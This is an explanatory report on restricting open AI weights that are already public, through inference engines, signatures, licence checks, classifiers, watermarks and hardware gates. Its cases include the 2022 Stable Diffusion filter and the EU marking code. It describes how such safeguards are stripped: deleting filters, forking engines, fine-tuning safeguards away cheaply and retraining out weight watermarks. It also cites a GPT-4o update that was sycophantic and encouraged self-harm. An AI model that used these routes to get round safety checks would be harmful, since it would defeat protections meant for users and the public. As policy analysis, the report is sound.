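# Inference software and trusted hardware as ways to restrict AI model weights that are already public

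## How released weights are run, and where a restriction could be placed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produces. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in tables called tensors. It computes its answers by converting the user's text into numbers and multiplying those numbers by the weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, have released the weights of some models as unencrypted files that anyone can download, copy and run.

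A publisher who regrets releasing a model's weights can do little about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it released the weights, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. Taking down OpenAI's own page would make the model harder to find, but nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they have. The paper also cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so a capability that worries the developer of a closed model today may be available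 in public weights within a year.

A weight file can't generate text without software and a processor to run it. The makers of either could try to build in a restriction, with software that will not load certain models or chips that will not run them without permission.

### From file to output

Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, can run on a desktop computer with a graphics processor (GPU). In the original version each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model fills about 16 gigabytes. Many home users prefer a quantised version, in which someone has rounded the weights so that they need fewer bits, with some loss of quality. Docker's *Inference engines*, a guide for developers, gives a figure of about 4.5 bits per weight for one popular setting. At that setting the model takes up roughly 4.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

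The two most important file formats are Safetensors and GGUF. Safetensors is the standard on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and stores the tensors, with the model's configuration in separate files. GGUF puts everything in one file: a format identifier, a version number, the number of tensors, metadata about the model (its architecture, how it splits text, and how its weights were rounded), and then the tensors themselves. Both formats hold data, not programs, so a publisher cannot hide a check in the file that would run by itself.

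The inference engine is the program that opens the weights file. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, uses the term for software that combines the model with the user's input to generate output, and uses "inference pipeline" for the whole route from prompt to answer, including any filters, signature checks and logging around the engine. The engine loads the tensors into memory, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model's layers then transform these vectors in turn, mostly by multiplying a vector *x* by a tensor of weights *W* and passing the product *Wx* to the next step. After the last layer, the engine has a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It picks one, usually at random but favouring high scores, adds it to the text and repeats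 the process. In the simplest case, a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

The engine runs the multiplications on the GPU through the driver, the software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip. It gives the driver small programs (kernels) and the addresses of the memory blocks they should work on. The resulting queue of arithmetic jobs doesn't include the model's name and is much like the queue from any other language model.

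Below the driver is firmware, low-level code that runs on the chip or the board. Some of it runs before any engine starts. According to Gloria Z, when a computer powers on, code in the processor's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which loads a bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system. Applications such as vLLM start last. In the early stages, the machine can require a valid cryptographic signature before it hands over control. These checks apply to the code that starts the machine, not to the weights, which an application opens much later as data.

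The chip then does the multiplication. A GPU is fast because it performs the same few operations on many numbers at once, whatever those numbers are. A manufacturer could in theory make a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits, so that it could run only that model, but Gloria Z doubts that the industry would accept it while model designs change so often. The results go back to the engine, which turns the chosen token into text for the application to display.

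Some runs skip some of these layers. An engine can do the whole calculation more slowly on the computer's central processor (CPU), without using the GPU's driver or firmware.

### The three engines

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's Llama model on a MacBook. He wrote in the original README that he had hacked it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly (quoted in Willison, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, 2026). It has since become the usual way to run a language model on consumer hardware. Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, looked after the project until it announced on 20 February 2026 that it was joining Hugging Face. Under the terms reported in gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), llama.cpp stays open source and community-led, its developers continue to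 maintain it, and Hugging Face provides long-term resources. The team released version 1.0.0 on 13 November. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), it supports more than 150 model architecture variants, and NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel help support their own hardware.

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised to keep Hugging Face open source and usable across clouds. The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By late October the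 department had not moved to block the deal. If the sale goes through, one company will make the chips, write their drivers and firmware, employ llama.cpp's core team and own the site where millions of developers download their models.

vLLM is for serving many people at once, typically from a data centre. It began in 2023 at the Sky Computing Lab of the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026 its creators and core maintainers launched a company around it, Inferact, with $150 million from investors at a valuation of $800 million, as Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026) records. Its advantage lies in scheduling: it interleaves the requests of many users token by token and hands out GPU memory in small blocks as each conversation grows. Red Hat, a software company that sells inference products, ran Llama 3.1 8B under both engines on one NVIDIA H200, a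 data-centre GPU. With a single user they were about equally fast. With 64 at once vLLM produced roughly 44 times as many tokens per second, in a setting that, as Red Hat notes, plays to vLLM's strengths.

Ollama lets users download and run a model locally with one command. According to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*, the company has 14 staff, counts 8.9 million developers a month, and raised $65 million in July 2026, bringing its total funding to $88 million. The local app is free, and the company charges for a cloud service that runs models too large for a laptop. Ollama is partly a layer over llama.cpp. It relied on that project at first, then introduced its own engine in May 2025. Version 0.30 uses llama.cpp again for GGUF files, alongside a separate engine for Apple's chips, according to Ollama's *Improved performance and model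 support with GGUF* (2026).

| Engine | Typical use | Weight files | Hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | One person, own machine | GGUF | Almost any CPU; GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Apple, Qualcomm and Moore Threads | MIT |
| vLLM | Many users, data centre | Mainly safetensors | Accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Google, among others | Apache 2.0 |
| Ollama | One-command local use, with a paid cloud | Mainly GGUF | CPUs; GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple | MIT |

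Both licences let anyone copy the code, change it and distribute the result as a fork, an independent version of the project. Copies are already widespread. The Linux distribution Debian, for example, keeps the source of llama.cpp in its own archive. People can also run weights with software other than these three. LM Studio and Jan, two other desktop tools, also use llama.cpp's engine, and Hugging Face's transformers library has been able to run GGUF files since September 2026 (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*).

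### Control points and the four conditions

A control point is a place in the path from weights to output where someone other than the user could refuse, limit or record the run. The inference engine could inspect a file before loading it. The driver or the firmware could accept only signed code. A future accelerator could require a licence, or send a remote party a signed report of the software it is running (remote attestation). Publishers could also encrypt the weights of models not yet released so that only approved hardware or software can decrypt them (encrypted release), but this would not restrict weights that are already public in readable form.

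Choosing among these places involves a trade-off. The engine has the most information about the model, because it reads the file containing the model's description and tensors, but it is also the part a user can most easily replace. The chip is very hard to replace or alter, but it receives only arithmetic operations.

Whether a given control point would work comes down to an argument with four premises:

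1. Somebody who wants the restriction has authority over the gate.
2. The gate recognises what it must refuse.
3. The user cannot cheaply remove the gate or go around it.
4. The gate covers the machines that matter.

If all four premises hold, that party can restrict the running of the weights. If even one fails, someone who has the weights and will spend effort and money to run them without restriction (a "determined weight holder") will succeed, because they need only one open route and are free to look for it.

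Different parties control the software that runs a released model. In a complaint about bugs that Willison (2026) quoted in March, Gerganov said there is "a long chain of components" from different parties between the typed task and the result. Anyone who wanted to restrict a model would face the same chain. The party in charge of a component must also want the restriction, and the current maintainers show little sign of wanting one. The official llama.cpp site advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits", and one of the first posts on Ollama's blog, in August 2023, compared an uncensored version of Llama 2 with the ordinary one.

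To load a GGUF file into Ollama, a user writes a one-line text file that points to it and then gives the model a name. The user chooses both the file name and the model name, so software that recognized restricted models by name would catch only people who had not thought to change the names. A more effective check would have to examine the model's contents.

Filters published with a model's weights clearly fail the removal condition. Developers often place filters around a model to catch harmful requests and answers, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, because they are separate programs that the user can leave out. A check inside an inference engine is somewhat harder to remove, since the user has to edit and rebuild the program. Ease of removal is a matter of degree, and a check that takes a hobbyist a weekend to remove might take a company's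 engineer ten minutes.

Coverage fails if the same weights run just as well somewhere else. llama.cpp and vLLM both offer other software an interface modelled on OpenAI's, and Red Hat describes moving an application from one to the other as essentially a change of web address. If one engine had a gate, its users could therefore easily switch to another. The coverage of a hardware gate depends on how many chips without it people already have, and that number is large because llama.cpp supports so many kinds of hardware. Its README lists GPUs from the Chinese maker Moore Threads, and a mode that splits a model between GPU and CPU when it is too big for the GPU's memory.

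### Three kinds of user

How much the four conditions require depends on which users the restriction has to stop. A casual user keeps the defaults. Brethof AI's *llama.cpp server and web UI review* describes the current installation process, which takes one command, requires no account, and automatically selects the version that suits the computer. Whatever the maintainers put into that default version would reach nearly everyone who installs it this way. A simple refusal would stop many of them, even if an expert could delete it in minutes.

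A company that follows rules may well have engineers who could remove a check, but it also has customers, auditors and lawyers, and it will leave the check in place if the law or a contract requires that. The third premise therefore hardly matters for this user. Recognition still matters a good deal, because a gate that blocked legitimate models by mistake would give even a law-abiding firm a reason to look for another engine.

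All four premises are doubtful only for the determined weight holder, who is also the user that people worried about misuse usually have in mind. Casper and colleagues point to modified open-weight image models, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casual users can also end up with an unrestricted model, because removing a restriction takes skill only once and the resulting file can then be copied and run like any other. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone can find them by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored".

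## Restrictions that could be built into an inference engine

The maintainers of an inference engine could add restrictions to it in any release. The engine opens the weight file, receives the prompt and generates the answer, so restrictions could apply at each of these steps. Maintainers could make the engine refuse files on a blocklist, load only files signed by an approved publisher, or require a server's approval before running a model. They could also make it check prompts and answers with a second model, or watermark its output.

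### Checks before the model loads

An engine with a blocklist would compute a fingerprint of the weight file and refuse to run the model if the fingerprint matched one on the list. The usual fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from every byte of a file. At two gigabytes a second, a plausible rate for a recent desktop, hashing the 16-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 8B takes eight seconds, and the engine could store the result for next time. If the list comes with the engine, the check works offline and nobody learns which models the user runs. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list and keep it current, and users who never update the engine will still have the old list. A plain hash also misses any copy altered by even one byte.

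An inference engine could use an allowlist of signed files to run only approved models. To sign a model, the publisher hashes its files and combines the hashes with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the files and that the holder of the private key made it. The engine would carry a list of accepted public keys and refuse any file that lacks a valid signature matching one of them. This check takes about as much time as a blocklist and affects privacy about as much. The burden would fall on people who modify models. When a hobbyist quantises or fine-tunes Llama, the hashes change and Meta's signature no longer fits, so the hobbyist would need approval from whoever manages the list of keys.

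Publishers already sign models, but to protect users. Google (2025) describes a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights" that an attacker can tamper with, and recommends signatures so that users can verify where a model came from and that nobody has changed it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, which Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, released in 2025. The tool uses a format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, in which one signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. Changing a configuration file therefore breaks the signature, just as changing the weights does. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can also check a signature against Sigstore's public log of signing events.

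In these schemes the user decides whether to check a model's signature. IBM signs models in its Granite family. Its instructions are to install the Sigstore tool and run a command that names the expected signer, an IBM address. NVIDIA marks signed models in its catalogue with a "Signed" badge, and customers can verify them with its public certificate before deployment.

A restrictive engine could use the same cryptography, but the maintainers or a government would choose the accepted signers. People who use IBM's command want to avoid tampered files and will welcome a warning, whereas people whose chosen model fails a compulsory check will want to bypass it. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is a proposal and not a standard, would extend signing to quantised weights and to each output. An allowlist could then include official quantised versions, but not the ones hobbyists make.

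With an online licence check, a remote server would decide whether the engine may load a model. The engine would first send the server the user's account number and the model's fingerprint. The server would check whether that account may run that model and, if so, return a signed permission with an expiry date. The engine would then verify the signature and load the weights. The exchange takes a fraction of a second, but the server's operator learns who runs which model and when, even if the prompts stay private. A permission that lasts thirty days would let a laptop run the model offline for that long, but withdrawing the permission could also take thirty days to have any effect.

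Many people run models locally to avoid depending on a server, and requiring a server's approval would be incompatible with llama.cpp's promise of "no API keys, no telemetry". A more basic weakness is that users of released weights already have the whole model in readable form. The server returns only a yes or a no, so an engine without the check can run the model without contacting the server. If the weights were encrypted, the server could enforce a refusal to some extent by withholding the decryption key.

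### Checks on prompts and answers

A bundled classifier is a second, smaller model that scores text for categories of harm. The engine would run it on each prompt before the main model started work, and on each answer before the user saw it. If any score exceeded a threshold, the engine would return a refusal. The engine wouldn't need to identify the main model, so the check would cover altered copies as well as the original.

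A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A classifier with one billion weights that reads everything once would therefore add about an eighth to the arithmetic of an eight-billion-weight model. It would take up about 0.6 gigabytes of memory at 4.5 bits per weight. The delay may bother users more, because they can't watch the words appear as the model writes them if the classifier has to approve the complete answer. The classifier works offline, so nothing needs to leave the machine.

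A filter inside the engine could in principle look at the model's internal calculations as well as its text. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a plug-in for vLLM that lets developers inspect and steer those calculations. It is intended for debugging. A bank, for example, might use it to find out why its assistant occasionally recommends a rival's product, and to correct the fault. Irene Ko, one of its developers, told IBM that it adds almost no overhead. A safety filter might use the same access, but whoever runs the engine decides whether to use vLLM-Hook and what it does.

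An inference engine could let the model answer but put a hidden watermark in the output. In text, it can do this through the random choice of each token. In one common design, the engine uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half before it picks the next token. Someone with the key can repeat the split at every position and count the tokens from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, the count should be near 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 such texts, so it is strong evidence of the watermark.

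Adding the watermark takes negligible extra arithmetic and needs no connection. But if the engine runs on the user's own computer, the key must be there too. The user can delete the step that adds the watermark, or use the key to watermark text that a person wrote.

| Restriction | What it needs | Cost in speed | Cost in privacy | Offline use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A list and someone to update it | Seconds when a file first loads | None if the list is local | Works, with an ageing list |
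| Approved signatures | Signing keys and a list of accepted signers | Seconds when a file first loads | None if the keys are local | Works |
| Bundled classifier | A second model | Extra arithmetic and memory on every request | None if it runs locally | Works |
| Watermark | A key and a detector | Very small | Small, unless each user has a different mark | Works |
| Online licence check | A server, accounts and a signing key | A fraction of a second per permission | The operator learns who runs what, and when | Stops when the permission expires |

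### Stable Diffusion in 2022

The clearest trial of such restrictions was the release of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text descriptions. Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and published the model for everyone twelve days later. The release included a filter for explicit images, a watermark and a licence that reserved the right to restrict use remotely.

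Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the filter's design from its source code because the developers hadn't documented it. When the model finished an image, the program passed it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases into vectors, with a picture's vector close to that of its description. The program then compared the image's vector *v* with 17 stored vectors *c*, each representing a forbidden concept. It used cosine similarity, *v·c* / (|*v*||*c*|), which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image. Three more vectors represented depictions of children, and an image close to any of them lowered the thresholds for the other 17.

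The developers had published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all of them concerned sex or nudity. The filter had no entry for violence or gore, so it let violent images through.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, asked for a picture with dolphins and got a black square.

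The filter was added to the code around the model three days before the public release. Boykis explains that it was part of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image models. People with a suitable graphics card could download the model and run it without the filter, and those who used the library could turn the filter off with a trivial edit. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses the watermark as its example of a mark that is easy to remove once the code is public.

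Clause 7 of the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022) lets the licensor block, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the licence, update the model electronically and change its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The licence does not specify a mechanism for any of this. Clause 2 also grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce and distribute the model, subject to the licence's conditions.

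RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains a closely related licence, cites the same clause but doesn't describe a mechanism either. It leaves each licensor to decide whether and how to enforce the clause. A weight file is data and can't connect to a network, so a remote restriction would have required a program on the user's machine that accepted remote commands. The nearest thing to one was a login. Boykis writes that the Hugging Face version required users to authenticate, but people could run the downloaded model on their own hardware instead. The clause therefore seems to be a legal right that licensors have no technical means to exercise.

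The RAIL Initiative argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because a licensor could start enforcing them at any time. This is plausible for an identifiable company but much less so for an anonymous user.

### Marks in the code and marks in the weights

Fernandez and colleagues proposed moving the watermark from the program into the model. Image generators like Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture, which a network called the decoder turns into pixels. The researchers first trained an extractor, a network that reads a 48-bit message from an image. They then adjusted the decoder's weights to minimise *L* = *L*<sub>m</sub> + λ*L*<sub>i</sub>, where *L*<sub>m</sub> measures how far the extracted bits are from a chosen signature, *L*<sub>i</sub> measures how visibly the image differs from the original decoder's, and λ, which they set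 to 2, balances the two. The adjustment took a minute on one GPU. Afterwards, every image from that decoder carried the signature, whichever program ran the decoder, and there was no separate watermarking step to delete.

To test an image, the detector counts how many of its 48 extracted bits match the signature. An unmarked image should match about half of them, and would match 41 or more only about three times in ten million. The researchers tried this on their own model, which was similar in design to Stable Diffusion. They set the threshold so that only one unmarked image in a billion would trigger the detector. It caught 99% of unedited images, 84% after cropping to a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

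They also gave each user a copy of the model with a different signature. They estimated that, with 100,000 users, one unedited image would be enough to identify the right person 98% of the time. This method reduces users' privacy, and it doesn't suit an ordinary public release, in which everyone downloads the same file.

A mark in the weights is harder to remove than one in the code, but it isn't permanent. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that training the model further can remove the Stable Signature mark without spoiling the images. Few casual users would attempt that, but a determined weight holder might, and could then share the unmarked model with everyone else.

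European rule-makers took up the same idea and then retreated from it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and independent experts drafted a voluntary code on how to comply. In December 2025, the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed that signatories who release open-weight models put marks in the weights during training. The experts acknowledged in the glossary that the security of this method is "inherently limited" because the watermarking key has to ship with the model, at least implicitly.

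By the second draft, which the European Commission (2026) released in March, the code only encouraged marking at the level of the model. The final version in June, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), kept that wording and defined "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It also makes allowances for software on the user's own machine. Signatories must attach digitally signed information to images and other files that can hold it, and must protect the signing key, except where the setting doesn't permit this, for example in local deployment. Providers of open-source models need only tell users in the documentation not to tamper with that information.

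Maris (2026), a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines* whether a stricter rule requiring open-source models to mark their output was feasible. He thought it should be enough for the duty to apply only to models placed on the market.

The duty to mark output is binding, although the code is not. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to the European Commission's online guide, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that open-source AI systems have to comply, but that open-source software, models and tools are exempt unless they are AI systems themselves. An engine like llama.cpp, or a bare weight file, is probably exempt. A company that combines the two into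 a chatbot and offers it in Europe has to mark the output. The law therefore puts the obligation on the firm, which is likely to comply anyway, and seems to require nothing of the engine's maintainers.

### What defaults achieve

Casper and colleagues think that filters can be very valuable to release with open weights, even though users can easily disable them. The benefit comes from people who leave the filter on, since disabling it requires finding out that this is possible, looking up how, and caring enough to do it. Rando and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's users ranged from children to professional artists. Many of these users presumably did not want to see explicit images. Neither Rando and colleagues nor Boykis measured how many people left the filter on, so the size of the effect is a guess.

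How much a default helps depends on the harm. Suppose an engine has a million users and 99% of them keep its watermark. That would deal with most of the problem of unlabelled AI images flooding social media, unless the other 1% produce most of the images. A default that blocks help with weapons would be less effective at the same rate, because 10,000 people would still have an unrestricted engine and the worry is that even one person will get help.

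Users are also more likely to leave a default restriction on if it doesn't interfere with what they are doing. Someone who asks for a picture of dolphins and gets a black square from the image filter has an innocent reason to disable the filter, and a traveller whose licence check fails on a plane has an innocent reason to disable the check. A watermark doesn't interrupt anyone, so it is the restriction casual users are most likely to leave on.

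Companies can rely too much on a default. Rando and colleagues complain that, without documentation, application developers could not assess the risks or add stronger filters where needed. A firm that built a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion and trusted its "safety filter" would have had no protection against gore.

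## Forking and what the law could add

The maintainers of an inference engine can add any of these checks to their next release, but the engine's open-source licence lets anyone remove them and publish the result as a fork.

### What the licences permit

The MIT licence, which covers llama.cpp and Ollama, lets anyone who has a copy of the software use it, change it, merge it with other code, publish it, sell it and pass the same rights on to others. They must keep the copyright notice and the licence text in every copy or substantial part. They don't have to explain what they want the software for, or publish their changes.

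Apache 2.0, vLLM's licence, is longer but gives much the same freedom. People who redistribute the software must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they change. Each contributor also licenses any patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe, though users lose that patent licence if they sue someone for patent infringement over the software. The licence doesn't cover trademarks, so a fork of vLLM might need another name.

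Maintainers can put the next version of a project under stricter terms, but people who already have an earlier version keep their rights to it. The Apache 2.0 copyright licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence contains neither word, and lawyers have sometimes argued about whether an owner could withdraw it. But it has no procedure for withdrawal, and a court would probably protect people who had relied on it. The question matters little for llama.cpp, because more than a thousand people have contributed code and generally keep the copyright in it, so Hugging Face couldn't withdraw the whole project on its own.

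Stricter terms could also mean that the engine was no longer open source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition sets ten criteria for licences. Under the sixth, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. A ban on using an engine for certain purposes would break this rule. The Stable Diffusion licence doesn't count as open source for the same reason. A ban on deleting a safety check would break the third criterion, which requires a licence to let people modify the program.

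The Open Source Definition covers licences, not what a program does, so an engine that refuses blocklisted models can still be open source as long as users are free to delete the blocklist. To forbid deletion, maintainers would have to give up the open-source licence and their place in Debian's main archive, which follows nearly identical rules.

### Why a fork defeats the gate for released weights

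Suppose llama.cpp's maintainers add a blocklist and put Llama 3.1 8B on it. The argument that this won't stop a determined person who has the weights rests on three premises: the old version is still available, it already runs the model, and everyone else can use a fork that one person makes.

The old version would still be available. Developers share llama.cpp through Git, which normally includes a project's whole history in every full copy, so the thousands of people who have copied the code also have every earlier version. Even if GitHub, which hosts the project, deleted it, copies would remain on their machines, in Debian's archive and inside other desktop programs.

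The old version also already runs the model. llama.cpp has supported Llama 3.1 since the summer of 2024. The model's weights and the calculations that use them don't change, so software that ran it in 2024 can run it just as well now. If every existing engine disappeared, a good programmer could write another. In July 2023 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published llama2.c, which runs Meta's Llama 2 models with about 700 lines of code. It generates text from the models, though it lacks most of llama.cpp's features and is much slower on large models.

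The third premise is that one competent fork is enough. Somebody has to find the check in the source code, delete it and rebuild the program, and everyone else can then download the result. Users of Stable Diffusion removed its image filter in much the same way in 2022. With vLLM, a fork might not even be necessary, because plug-ins such as IBM's vLLM-Hook can already change how a model runs. (A chip that accepts only firmware signed by its maker is a different matter, since an altered copy won't run on it.)

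For weights that are already public, and on the computers people have now, all three premises hold.

### What it costs to keep a fork alive

The best objection is that forks need maintenance. In March 2024 researchers at Databricks, a data company, published several flaws in the code that loads GGUF files, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious file. A fork that nobody maintains won't get the fixes, nor will it get the kernels that new chips need or the code that new model designs need. Most users will stay with the main project anyway, because they have heard of it and other programs include it.

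KoboldCpp, an existing fork of llama.cpp, gives an idea of how much work forking takes. It appeared within weeks of llama.cpp's release in March 2023 and is popular with people who use models to write fiction. A small group of volunteers has maintained it since, mostly by merging in the main project's improvements. It still opens the older weight files that llama.cpp stopped supporting when it adopted GGUF.

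Iwan Kawrakow, who designed many of llama.cpp's methods for quantising weights, has run a more independent fork, ik_llama.cpp, since 2024. It is faster on some machines and adds its own quantisation methods. But its documentation lists only CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs as fully supported, far fewer types of hardware than llama.cpp supports. One expert can evidently maintain a very good engine for the most common hardware, but not for all of it. Even Ollama, which has paid staff and investors, went back to llama.cpp for GGUF files after trying its own engine.

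How much work a fork takes depends on how far it departs from the original. A fork that only deletes a blocklist takes little work, because its maintainer repeats the same small deletion after each release, and a script can do most of that. Security fixes and support for new models come from the main project. The objection about maintenance becomes serious only if the main project stops publishing its code under an open licence, because the fork then needs its own engineers.

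Companies that depend on the software may pay for those engineers. Redis, a widely used database, dropped its open-source licence on 20 March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced a fork called Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Companies that rely on vLLM might well fund a fork if vLLM's new owners closed it, but they would have less reason to fund one whose only purpose was to run forbidden models.

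Even an abandoned fork may be good enough to run weights that are already released. A hobbyist who runs one trusted file on a laptop without a network connection has little need for security fixes. If the program doesn't work on next year's GPU, the hobbyist can keep this year's or use the CPU. A company that serves the public does need the fixes, but such companies also tend to obey the law.

The objection is stronger for future models. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 with an unusual design, and llama.cpp couldn't run it until late November. If the main project had closed its code before then, users of a fork might have waited longer. A delay of a few months could help if it gave people time to prepare for a dangerous model. But publishers of open models usually want people to run them. vLLM could run Qwen3-Next from the start, and OpenAI worked with the developers of several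 engines before it released gpt-oss. Such a publisher could send the necessary code to a fork as easily as to the main project.

AI is also making this kind of engineering cheaper. Willison (2026) mentions in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI had its Sol model reduce the company's end-to-end serving costs by 20%. That work overlaps with maintaining a fork. One person with a good coding model may soon be able to maintain a fork that needed a team of specialists in 2024.

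None of this affects casual users, who would still get the gate with the main version.

### Who wants limits on open models

A copyright licence gives the copyright owner's permission, so it is no defence against a statute. In principle, a government could ban distributing inference engines that lack an approved gate. Public debate so far has mostly been about the models rather than inference software.

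The US Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese AI companies' software in 2025, and some officials later sought to limit the use of open models, according to reports cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Technology firms replied on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison.

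The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still think a ban is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in open models, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or push innovation overseas.

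Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies that signed the letter were sincere. NVIDIA, for one, sells chips to people who run open models. Some of the signatories are also the organisations best placed to add a gate to an inference engine. Hugging Face employs llama.cpp's core team, and the Linux Foundation is the parent of the foundation that hosts vLLM. The letter doesn't discuss engines, but a government that wanted to restrict them could hardly count on these organisations to add gates voluntarily.

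Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. He wanted a crackdown on companies that train their models on an industrial scale using the outputs of other companies' models, but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

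*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) sets out the main argument for restriction, which is that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough. The same experiment worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, so he doubts that restricting open weights would solve the problem. However, OpenAI can withdraw its fine-tuning service, and no one can withdraw weights that have been downloaded. The open letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time an open model's harms have been demonstrated, it is too late to recall the model. This is probably the strongest reason to act early, though it supports restricting the release of models, not the engines that run them.

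Gomes expects that restrictions without a supervised alternative would drive people to informal channels and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. A ban on unrestricted engines could easily have that effect. Someone who now downloads llama.cpp from its official page would instead get an unofficial build from a stranger, with a greater risk of malware.

Such a ban would also need a workable definition of inference software. If it covered only programs presented as inference engines, it would miss Karpathy's 700-line program. If it covered any software that can multiply a model's weights by a vector, it would include PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use. Some engines, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's LMDeploy, come from outside the United States. American law could stop American sites from hosting them, but it couldn't stop Chinese sites.

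Governments have tried to suppress or control freely copied software before, with mixed results.

### DVD decryption software

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Approved players contained secret keys that unlocked the discs, and manufacturers had to accept the industry's conditions to get the keys. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, published DeCSS, a Windows program that decrypted DVDs without approval. He and two collaborators had obtained a key from a commercial software player whose maker had failed to hide it properly.

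In January 2000 eight studios sued people who had posted the program, including Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that bans distributing tools designed to get around a lock on copyrighted works. In August 2000 a federal court in New York ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. An appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. It agreed that computer code is speech, but held that Congress may restrict what code does if the restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to the ideas expressed and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

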